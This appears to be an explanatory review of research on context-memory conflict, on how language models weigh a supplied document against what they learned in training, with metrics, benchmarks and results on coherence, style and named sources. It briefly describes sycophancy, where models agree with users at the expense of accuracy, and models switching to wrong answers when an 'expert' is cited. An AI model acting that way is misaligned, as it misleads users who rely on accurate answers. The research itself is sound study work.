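# When a supplied document contradicts what a language model knows

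## What is a conflict between a document and a model's knowledge, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns facts. Most such models can name the capital of the Kingdom of France without help, for example. People often supply a document with their question, by pasting it, uploading it or letting a search tool fetch it, and occasionally the document contradicts what the model learned. The model can then give either the document's answer or the one it learned in training.

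Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, built thousands of cases in which a document contradicts a model's knowledge. In one, a model correctly answers that the capital of the Kingdom of France was Paris and gives sensible reasons, such as the city's central location and its long history as a royal centre. It then receives a passage that falsely names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital. ChatGPT wrote the passage at the researchers' request. It is fluent, cites the French government's official website, and says the royal palace is in Néma. When asked the question again, the model can stick with Paris, switch to Néma, or point out that the passage disagrees with what it learned.

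Researchers call what a model learned in training its *parametric knowledge*, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights as one would in a database, so researchers usually infer what a model knows from its *closed-book answer*, the answer it gives with no document present. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it is used, including the question, any instructions and any document. Reading the context does not change the weights.

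Training has two broad stages. Pretraining produces the text predictor, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant, partly by showing it instructions with good responses (instruction tuning) and partly by rewarding the kinds of answer people prefer.

A model also has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a model released that September, gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. A single cutoff date is a simplification. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which accuracy suddenly fell. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, showed drops at February 2023 and December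 2024, and it refused to answer nearly half the questions about the months in between. *Dated Data* (2024) traces some gaps of this kind to collections of web pages whose contents are older than the date on the collection. A document written well before the official cutoff can therefore contain information the model lacks.

The common remedy for old or missing knowledge is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search step fetches documents and puts them in the model's context before it answers. This does not change the model's weights, so the model can still draw on the old answer as well as the new document. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) regard conflicts as inevitable under this arrangement.

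### Three kinds of conflict

The survey sorts conflicts by where the two incompatible claims come from. In a *context-memory conflict*, the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as the Néma passage does. In an *inter-context conflict*, two pieces of context contradict each other, regardless of what the model knows. For instance, a search might return one page that names Paris and another that names Néma. In an *intra-memory conflict*, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it gives different answers when the same question is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this kind mainly to contradictions in the training data.

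The three kinds of conflict occur together in real use. A test of context-memory conflict has to exclude the other two, because a document can't contradict a model that has no settled answer, and a model given several disagreeing documents may simply choose the answer that most of them support.

Tests also create conflicts far more often than they arise in ordinary use. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture on a Copenhagen group's research, Augenstein (2025) reports that such conflicts were rare in text retrieved from the web for checking claims, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their influence. The rates in this literature describe what a model does once a conflict exists, not how often a user will encounter one.

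### Memory and truth

Xu and colleagues name two main causes of context-memory conflict: either the world has changed since training and the document is up to date, or the document contains misinformation and the model's older knowledge is correct.

A model's memory is also often simply wrong. Xie and colleagues asked models who produced the film *The Cardinal*. One closed-book answer was Martin Ransohoff, with a plausible career history. The passage that contradicted this answer correctly named Otto Preminger. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, the 2023 version of GPT-4 gave correct closed-book answers to 50.8% of the questions and wrong answers to 48.7%. A model can therefore make a mistake by rejecting a true document as well as by accepting a false one.

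*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) divides the possibilities into four cases. Its "documents" are the outputs of software tools the model has called, but the same logic applies to other supplied documents.

| Closed-book answer | Document | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer both support |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the closed-book answer |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the document |
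| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both, report the disagreement and decline to answer |

A model that always favours the same source will get at least one of the four rows wrong. The last row is based partly on the judgement of two annotators, who labelled the best response in 100 conflict scenarios without knowing which case they were looking at. They generally preferred an assistant that points out the disagreement to one that silently picks a side.

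Researchers differ on whether to score answers against the supplied document or against the truth. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage on the American declaration of war on Germany in 1917 and changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". They then treated "Taiwan" as the correct answer and "Germany" as a failure to read the passage. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, instead count it as a mistake when a model repeats an altered fact. The first approach measures *faithfulness*, or how well an answer agrees with the document, and the second measures *factual correctness*, or how well it agrees with the world. The same response can be a success under one and an error under the other, so two papers may seem to reach opposite verdicts on a model only because they score answers differently.

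### The standard test

Most experiments follow one procedure, with variations at each step that affect what the final number means.

The experimenter first gets the model's closed-book answer, which it gives without seeing the document. Xie and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a short background text to support it, and discarded questions where the model said it did not know. They kept wrong answers because the weights store these too. Varlamov and colleagues instead required a best guess every time, because some models otherwise declined so often that whole rows of the table were almost empty. They acknowledge that this makes their figures for keeping a correct answer an upper bound on what ordinary use would show.

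Whatever the rule, the experimenter has to repeat this step for every model, because a passage that contradicts what one model knows may be new information to another. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared five models on 1,825 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before the models' reported cutoffs. With no passage, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749.

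The next step is to check that the model's answer is stable. Xie and colleagues gave each model its own background text as evidence, repeated the question, and dropped the item if the answer changed. On PopQA, this removed between 2.3% of items (Llama2-70B) and 16.6% (Vicuna-33B). In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted something as a model's belief only if the model gave the same answer to several rewordings of the prompt and rejected the contrary answer. They didn't rely on a single yes-or-no question because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, which means that a model that says yes to "Is it Paris?" might also say yes to "Is it Néma?"

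Strict filtering limits how far results generalize. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if all five models in their study answered it correctly at least 80% of the time unaided. They sampled 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept 86. Results on those questions may not hold for facts that models answer less reliably. Lai and Huang ask each question only once, which requires fewer runs for each new model but will let in some lucky guesses.

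The third step is to write the contradicting passage, called a *counterfactual passage* when it states something false. The oldest method is *entity substitution*, which swaps one name for another and changes nothing else, as in the Taiwan example. Wu and colleagues similarly altered numbers, multiplying drug doses and sports records by factors from 0.1 to 10. In more recent studies, a language model writes a whole passage supporting the planted answer. The choice of method matters a good deal, because Xie and colleagues found that models tended to keep their original answers when names were swapped but to adopt the planted answer when given a fluent passage.

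A composed passage needs checking because it may not support its intended answer. Xie and colleagues used a second model to check that the answer follows from each passage, and that model was right on 99% of the 200 examples they inspected by hand. In *FutureBench*, an automatic filter requires each false passage to contain the planted answer and omit the true one. Lai and Huang also match the passages for length and write them all in the same news style, so that a model cannot identify the false one by its length or style.

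The experimenter then asks the original question again, this time with the passage in the context, and classifies the reply. Longpre and colleagues used three categories: the original answer, the substitute and anything else. Xie and colleagues turned the question into a multiple-choice item with an "Uncertain" option, which makes replies easy to classify but limits the model to the listed options. Classifying free-text replies introduces errors. In a hand-labelled sample, the automatic scorer in *MemToC* identified every reply that followed the tool, but only 71% of those in which the model declined to answer.

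Sorting responses only by which answer the model chose also ignores whether it warned the user, which a user would care about. A response that follows the passage but mentions that it looks doubtful is counted the same as one that follows it without comment. Luo and colleagues found an explicit warning in roughly a third of multiple-choice responses, although every prompt contained a conflict.

### Three measures

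The most common summary of such a test is the *memorization ratio*, which Longpre and colleagues introduced:

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is the number of replies that keep the closed-book answer (m for memory), and f_c is the number that give the document's answer (c for context). Suppose that of 100 replies, 30 keep the closed-book answer, 60 give the document's answer and 10 are uncertain. Then M = 30 / (30 + 60), or about 33%.

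The formula leaves out uncertain replies, so a second model with 3 replies from memory, 6 from the document and 91 expressions of doubt would also have a ratio of 33%, though anyone who used both models would notice the difference. According to *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a value near zero may mean that the model gave up a fact it knew or that it never knew the fact, and the ratio does not distinguish the two cases. Careful closed-book screening is the main protection against this ambiguity. The ratio also does not depend on whether the model's memory or the document was right.

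Wu and colleagues bring truth in with two further measures. Write r(q) for the closed-book answer to a question q, and r(q|c) for the answer to the same question with the context c. Then:

Context bias = the probability that r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(q) was right

Prior bias = the probability that r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(q) was wrong

Context bias is how often a model that answers a question correctly on its own gets it wrong when given a false document. Prior bias is how often a model that answers a question incorrectly on its own still gets it wrong when given a true document. Both rates count any wrong answer, including one that matches neither the document nor the model's original answer.

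The ratio M does not measure how often the model is wrong. For the 100 replies above, M is 33% in both of the following cases. If all the documents were false and all the closed-book answers correct, the 60 replies that followed the document are errors, and context bias is 60%. (It is 70% if the experimenter counts uncertain replies as wrong, so papers need to state whether they do.) If the documents were true and the closed-book answers wrong, those 60 replies are correct and the 30 that kept the closed-book answer are errors, so prior bias is 30%.

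### Why a test needs true documents

Many experiments supply only false passages and rate models higher for resisting them. Wu and colleagues object that a model can excel at such a test by ignoring every document it receives. That model would have a context bias of zero and a prior bias of 100%, but the test would miss the prior bias because measuring it requires true documents. The model would also be useless for answering questions about today's news from a supplied article.

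Simple arithmetic shows that the objection is general. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give a system +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and write π for the share of documents that are right. In the simplest case, either the document or the model's own knowledge is right each time, but never both. A model that always copies the document scores π − (1 − π), or 2π − 1, on average, and a model that always ignores it scores 1 − 2π. The model that ignores documents therefore gets a perfect score of 1 when they are all false, as does the model that copies them when they are all true. When half the documents are true, both models score 0.

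They also prove that, if deployments differ only in π, the score of any rule that ignores π lies on a straight line between its score on wrong documents and its score on right ones. Both scores are therefore needed, and are enough, to calculate how the rule would do at any mixture of wrong and right documents.

The better recent tests report both how often a model repeats the answer in a false passage and how often it answers correctly when given a true one. In *FutureBench*, each question comes with a true passage, a false one and one that leaves the question open. When the instructions allowed GPT-5.1 to use both the passage and its own knowledge, it gave the false answer for 42.7% of the false passages about events before its knowledge cutoff, and the correct answer for 92.3% of the true ones.

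## Why did early studies find models stubborn and later ones find them compliant?

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues reported that question-answering models often ignored a passage that contradicted what they had learned. Two years later, Xie and colleagues reported that models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually accepted a contradicting passage if it was well written. Although both groups used the memorization ratio, their findings are not directly comparable, because the passages, the models, their training and the instructions all changed between the two studies.

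### Swapped names in 2021

Longpre and colleagues studied systems with two parts, a retriever that finds a document and a reader that answers the question from it. Their main reader was T5, a text-generating model in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, which they trained further on question-answering examples. They used Natural Questions (real search queries paired with Wikipedia passages) for one version and NewsQA (questions about news articles) for another.

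Their software picked out questions whose answer is a person, a date, a number, an organization or a place. It then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. The researchers graded a sample by hand and found that the new answer fitted the passage grammatically in 84% of cases, compared with 98% in unaltered passages.

They then tested each model on altered passages, using only questions it had answered correctly from the original text. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the answer in the altered passage more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and the NewsQA model did so in up to 75%. Many of the other replies matched neither answer. In a sample of 40 of these, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For instance, one altered passage stated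 that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". The original answer was "The Crazy Chicken", and the model replied "the oiled bird".

Much of the stubbornness came from the extra training, because models most often repeated answers they had seen there. In one comparison, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and only 1.5% on new questions with answers from outside the training set. On the new questions, a model may have had no remembered answer, since the screening only required it to answer correctly with the original passage in view. On the training questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest.

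The quality of the training passages also mattered. When a retriever returns a passage that lacks the answer, the reader can only get the question right by memorizing the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that the worse the retriever they used in training, the more the reader later relied on memory. When they added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. T5 could therefore follow a passage with a swapped name after training on such passages.

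### Coherent passages in 2023

Xie and colleagues suspected that models seemed stubborn because of the passages they were given. In one example, "London" replaces "Washington, D.C." in a sentence, which then states that London is the capital of the USA and that the Washington Monument is one of its landmarks. When they asked ChatGPT for the capital, it answered Washington, D.C. The swap left the country and the monument in place, and both are associated with Washington. The passage therefore still supports the old answer for a model that uses the whole context to predict its answer.

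To remove such clues, they had a language model write each contradicting passage from scratch. If the tested model's closed-book answer to a PopQA question was wrong, they planted the true answer, and if it was right, they planted another entity of the same kind. They also used StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. For these, they planted the opposite of the model's answer. They then asked ChatGPT to write a short piece of evidence for each planted answer, making up whatever it needed but keeping the passage as realistic as possible.

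The checks described earlier, on whether each passage supports its answer and whether the model's own answer is stable, removed a large share of the questions. Of 14,267 PopQA questions, 9,544 remained for GPT-4, 7,949 for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model.

The central experiment compared the two kinds of passage on the same PopQA questions. The researchers made the swapped version by changing the name in the background text that the model had written to support its own answer. ChatGPT composed the other version. In both cases, the researchers told the model to choose an answer according to the given information "and your knowledge", so it could use either source. The models tended to keep their original answers when they were given swapped names and to switch when they were given composed passages.

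When Llama2-7B, a small open model, adopted the planted answer, it rarely did so by a narrow margin. Xie and colleagues looked at 1,000 such cases, and in 91.3% of them the model gave that answer a probability of at least 95%.

They also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a composed passage. In 34 of them, the question or the passage was largely at fault. One passage claimed that snow is black. Another claimed that EuroBasket 1953 was a cycling event, although the name indicates basketball. A third described the horror film *The Fly* as a romance, which does not really contradict the model's answer because a film can be both. In cases like these it was reasonable for a model to keep its answer, so the rate of unreasonable stubbornness was lower than the raw figures suggest.

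The two kinds of passage differ in more than coherence, which weakens the comparison. A swapped passage gives the model's own reasons for the old answer with one name changed. A composed passage replaces those reasons with new ones for the planted answer, such as a French government website that supposedly lists Néma as the capital. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing old clues from the effect of adding new support. The result also holds only when the passage appears alone, since the models kept their original answers much more often when a second passage supported those answers.

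### Real documents that correct a mistake

Both these studies used invented passages, most of them false. People who connect a model to a search tool usually hope for the opposite, that a genuine document will correct the model's mistake. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested that case with six existing question-answering datasets.

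The researchers asked each model every question without a document and discarded the questions it answered correctly, along with those where its wrong answer did not conflict with the document, for example because it was merely too broad. They then asked the model the remaining questions again, each with a human-written passage that contained the right answer. For example, without the passage, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the passage he caught cholera.

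The models rarely repeated their old mistakes instead of updating their answers. Across the datasets, Llama2-7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model, in 0.1% to 6.2%. GPT-3.5 did so in 3.5% of cases on average, though the rate reached 12% on one set of trivia questions.

On average, Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both switched to the correct answer about 77% of the time and to a new wrong answer about 21% of the time. The second figure overstates how often the models misread the document. When the researchers checked by hand 100 of Mixtral's new answers that had been marked wrong, they found that 42 were only in the wrong format and another 23 were correct.

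The scoring method also affects the retention figures. Exact matching treats "three" and "3" as different answers, so it can mark a correct closed-book answer as wrong. The document then agrees with the model's original answer, and when the model keeps that answer, the experimenter records a failure to update. When Kortukov and colleagues used exact matching and dropped their filters, Llama2-7B appeared to retain its old answer in 2.1% to 9.2% of cases.

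In the few real failures, the model's old answer often appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and mentioned Beyoncé as a guest, and the model answered "Beyoncé" both with and without the document. For Llama2-7B, the old answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all the documents, depending on the dataset, but in 32% to 88% of those that failed to change the model's answer. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect *parametric bias*.

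Two further experiments tested whether the old answer was the cause. In the first, the researchers masked it wherever it appeared in the document. This mostly lowered retention, but by at most 1.8 percentage points, and many of the affected replies became new wrong answers instead of right ones. In the second, they added the old answer after the document under the label "Unrelated text". That should not mislead a human reader, but on Natural Questions it raised Llama2-7B's retention rate from 1.4% to 12.5%.

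Documents often mention outdated answers. For example, a page about a current office-holder usually names the previous ones. Kortukov and colleagues took questions whose answers change over time and looked for each model's closed-book answer on the web page that gives the current answer. They found it on 23% to 34% of the pages. Depending on the model, 44% to 62% of the answers they found were wrong.

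Two features of the design probably helped the models update. For four of the six datasets, the researchers instructed the model to extract the answer directly from the context, which discourages answering from memory. The conflicts also involved only wrong closed-book answers, and the researchers did not check whether these were stable, so some may have been guesses that a document could easily change. The low retention rates are good evidence that a document can correct a model's mistakes, but they don't show how easily it would override something the model knows.

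### One false sentence and five recent models

For models from 2026, the closest equivalent is a preprint by an independent researcher. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put 450 PopQA questions to five models. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the sentence preceded the question. In another, the model first answered the question unaided, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge.

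The table gives each model's accuracy with no context, then the share of replies that adopted the false answer in each condition. For DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figures for the sentence alone are averages over three equal groups of questions.

| Model | Correct with no context | False sentence alone | After committing to an answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
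| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models adopted the false answer almost every time. Llama 4 Maverick rejected the false answer more often. Some of the sentences it rejected were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, the American senator. But most of its rejections were on questions it had answered correctly by itself.

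Every model was less compliant after committing to an answer, although Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek's large drop is partly hedging, since about a quarter of its replies in this condition gave neither answer. It isn't clear that the commitment caused these drops, because the second message also announced that a new source disagreed. In a variant without that announcement, a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. Claude adopted the false answer 94.2% of the time in that version and GPT-5.5 98.2%. The longer conversation therefore reduced compliance much more than the reminder did, but it differed in two ways, by using separate messages and by announcing the disagreement.

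How well known the subject was also mattered after a commitment. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. From the most obscure group to the most popular, the share of false answers fell from 95.3% to 71.7% for Claude, from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama. Gemini's barely moved, from 96.0% to 94.5%. With the sentence alone, popularity made almost no difference for Claude, which adopted the false answer for 98.7% of even the most popular subjects.

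Telling the models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Claude had accepted the same kind of false sentence 99.1% of the time, but with this instruction it did so only 7.6% of the time, and never for the most popular subjects. DeepSeek and Llama followed the instruction much less reliably. When told to rely only on the document, all five models accepted the false sentence in nearly every case.

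These numbers have several limitations. They come from one author's preprint, and a bare assertion is not much like a document someone might upload or retrieve. The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help, and the study did not exclude the rest, so in many cases the false sentence contradicted a wrong answer or a guess. A model that can't name the director of an obscure film has little basis for rejecting a sentence that does. The results for popular subjects are better evidence about known facts, but each rests on about 150 questions, most of them about creative works. The preprint is also careless in places. Its discussion gives GPT-5.5's figure for popular subjects as 94.6%, which is the figure for obscure subjects in its results.

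### How much does coherence explain?

Coherence explains the contrast within Xie and colleagues' experiment well, where the same models answered the same questions and only the passages changed. It explains the gap between their study and the 2021 study less well, because another group had already found that a model complied with incoherent passages. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) applied the 2021 name-swapping method to 21,188 questions from Natural Questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly unaided. GPT-3 kept its original answer only 4.5% of the time and gave the planted one 85.4% of the time, compared with 20% and 33% for the T5 reader.

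Besides the model, the main difference was the prompt. Si and colleagues showed GPT-3 sixteen worked examples before each question. Every example contained an altered passage and gave the planted answer as the correct reply, which showed that the task was to report what the passage stated. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, also used swapped names and found that such examples helped. Their best results came from combining the examples with an explicit instruction and a question about what the passage's narrator believes. Examples in the prompt seem to have had the same effect on these models as altered training data had on T5.

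The effect of model size also reversed between the T5 and GPT-3 studies, so larger models are not always more stubborn. Among the T5 readers, larger models gave memorized answers more often. When Si and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3, the one with 175 billion parameters kept its original answer 7.2% of the time, against 14.8% for the one with 6.7 billion.

The later experiments also suggest that coherence matters because it leaves no clues to the old answer. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences contained no supporting detail, yet most of the models accepted them when they came alone, so elaborate invented evidence is apparently unnecessary. Like ChatGPT's composed passages, those sentences contained nothing that pointed to the old answer, whereas a swapped passage is full of such clues. Kortukov and colleagues found that even in genuine documents, a stray mention of the old answer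 brought back some of the mistakes. This is an inference across studies, since Jeripity Venkata did not compare coherent and incoherent passages on the same questions.

Even a fluent passage with no leftover clues does not always get a model to adopt the planted answer. In *FutureBench*, GPT-5.1 did so less than half the time for events before its knowledge cutoff. Its instructions left it as free to use its own knowledge as the models of 2023 had been. Those earlier models accepted most of their passages, so the difference must come from the models, the facts in question or some property of the passages other than coherence.

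## What makes a false passage persuasive to a model?

When two passages are equally coherent, a model might be more likely to adopt the answer from one that addresses the question directly, sounds certain, cites studies or names an official source. People also rely on some of these features. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) showed annotators Google results that gave different answers to a factual question and asked why they believed one of them. Annotators most often chose the answer that the most pages supported, but they also relied on common sense and on how trustworthy the sources were.

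A false passage's persuasiveness also depends on the answer planted in it. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted an altered number less often the further it was from their own answer, and Sun and colleagues compared more and less plausible contradictions. Several experiments control for this by keeping the planted answer fixed and changing only the text around it.

### Measuring persuasiveness

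The memorization ratio registers only whether an answer changed. A passage can also make a model less sure of its answer without changing it, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer before it produces one. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* defines a *persuasion score* that captures such shifts. Write p(a | q) for the probability of answer a to question q, and p(a | c, q) for its probability when the context c precedes the question. Then:

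ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, here in nats, of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A context that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged scores 0. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to Ljubljana being the capital of Slovenia and 10% to a false answer, and a false sentence in the context reverses the two. The score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 nats.

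The score measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so a true sentence that raised the probability of Ljubljana from 90% to 99% would also score slightly above zero. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) later proposed a targeted score that measures how far a context moves the probabilities towards a chosen answer.

In the study that introduced the original score, researchers tested Pythia, a family of open research models from 2023 with up to 12 billion parameters, by placing short sentences before questions about 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages. Sentences that mentioned the subject of the question scored higher than sentences about something else. With open questions, this difference was significant for 95% to 100% of the kinds of fact, depending on the model. With yes-or-no questions, it was significant for 83% to 100%.

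Assertive wording had a narrower effect. Adding "Definitely" to a sentence tended to raise its score for yes-or-no questions but not for open ones. The researchers suggest that "definitely" may make "Yes" a more likely next word, in which case the model is responding to a common word pairing rather than to the speaker's confidence.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the model adopts the planted answer. In one Pythia model, the sentences that changed the model's answer to the planted one scored significantly higher than the rest for 59% of the kinds of fact when the questions were open, but for only 34% when they were yes-or-no questions.

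### Relevance, style and genre

Template sentences can't show much about the effect of scientific references or an objective tone, so Wan, Wallace and Klein used paragraphs from real websites (*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, 2024). They had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether bees are the most important pollinators. They turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and extracted the part of each page that best matched the question. Two language models labelled the answer each page supported, and the researchers dropped pages on which the labels disagreed. For Llama-2 Chat, one of five models in the study, this left 2,208 paragraphs on 238 questions.

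In each trial, the researchers gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to use only the information in them. A paragraph's *win-rate* is the share of its trials in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported. The researchers presented the paragraphs in both orders and compared each one with at least five opposing paragraphs.

A paragraph's similarity to the question, as measured by a separate search model, strongly predicted its win-rate for every model except GPT-4. Neither its readability nor the variety of its vocabulary predicted its win-rate.

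Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs to test for cause and effect. Some edits added information or scientific references, or made the text more objective, technical or confident. Others made the paragraph more relevant to the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the signs of credibility had little effect on the win-rate or lowered it, while the relevance edits raised it substantially. One of the successful edits only added an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question.

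When the researchers asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings had little relation to the win-rates. Testing a model's answers is therefore a better way to learn what convinces it than asking it.

This experiment measures which of two real passages a model favors on a disputed question, not whether one false passage can override a fact the model knows. The instruction to use only the text also discouraged the models from drawing on what they knew. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that. They used a language model to write false passages and then restyle each one as a Wikipedia entry, a news report, a science reference, a blog post, technical prose or confident prose. They tested each model on questions it had answered correctly unaided.

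Which style misled the models most depended on the type of question. Encyclopedic and scientific versions misled them more on questions about a single fact, while news reports and confident prose misled them more on questions that required combining facts. Peng and colleagues rescaled the results to make these differences visible, so their comparison ranks the styles but doesn't show how large the differences were. Style probably could not have had much effect on single-fact questions, because the memorization ratio was below 20% for every model. Restyling a passage with a language model may also change which details it contains, as well as its tone.

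### Passages found by real searches

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked whether effects like these occur outside constructed tests. They collected 1,329 claims that human fact-checkers had assessed and used Google and Bing to retrieve web passages about them. Annotators marked whether each passage supported or refuted its claim. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-passage pairs. About half of the retrieved passages took no clear position or gave too little information to settle the claim, a problem that artificial datasets usually leave out.

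Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, judged each claim with and without the passage. The researchers scored, from −1 to 1, how far the passage moved the model's probabilities towards the verdict that the passage supported. They then looked for features of the passages that were associated with higher scores.

No single feature mattered much. For supporting passages in ConflictQA, the artificial dataset from Xie and colleagues' study, the score correlated most strongly with overlap in wording between claim and passage. In DRUID, that correlation was low. Augenstein, a co-author, later summarized the work as showing that models prioritize passages similar to the query, a stronger claim than the DRUID results support. References to outside sources had little effect in either dataset, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' findings. Llama also made less use of long refuting passages than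 of short ones.

The origin of a passage was more informative. Both models relied more on refuting passages from fact-checking websites. The source itself could be the reason, but fact-checkers also write directly about the claim, use assertive language and give several arguments at once. The analysis is correlational, so it can't separate these explanations. It suggests that relevance has a smaller effect in practice than in edited paragraphs, perhaps because a search engine has already removed most irrelevant passages. Both models are small by current standards, and a larger one might use the passages differently.

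### Named sources

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a source by changing its name and keeping the information the same. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used this method on 13 open models, with fictional facts so that no model had relevant knowledge. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, organization or other entity that differed in one value, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how the model's probabilities changed when they attributed each table to an invented source.

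All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models generally ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers, but academic titles made only a slight difference.

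For Gemma-3-4B, a small model, whether a table had a named source mattered much more than how credible that source was. Attributing a table to a government agency shifted the probabilities in its favour by 29.6 percentage points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other was attributed to a social media user.

*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that models were more likely to cite documents labelled as written by humans, even when a language model had written them.

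Two studies from September 2026 tested whether a named source can make a model abandon a correct answer. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They asked each question without a cue, then with one added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option X." For each question, they picked one wrong option and used it in every misleading version. Their main measure resembles context bias, but it counts only switches from the right answer to the named wrong option.

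Overall, the models made that switch 41.1% of the time when the sentence mentioned an expert and 12.5% of the time when it mentioned "most people who saw this question". In other versions, the source was "correct" 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table gives each model's rate of switching.

| Model | Most people | Subject expert | Source correct 20% of the time | Source correct 50% of the time | Source correct 90% of the time |
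|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.1% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.4% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

These questions were hard, and the models answered only about half of them correctly without a cue, so some of the abandoned answers were probably guesses. The researchers also disabled extended reasoning where they could and required a single-letter reply. Language made a large difference for some models. Claude switched answers 14.2% of the time overall, but only 3.8% of the time in English, across the four kinds of source in the main comparison (an expert, a majority, a student and another AI assistant).

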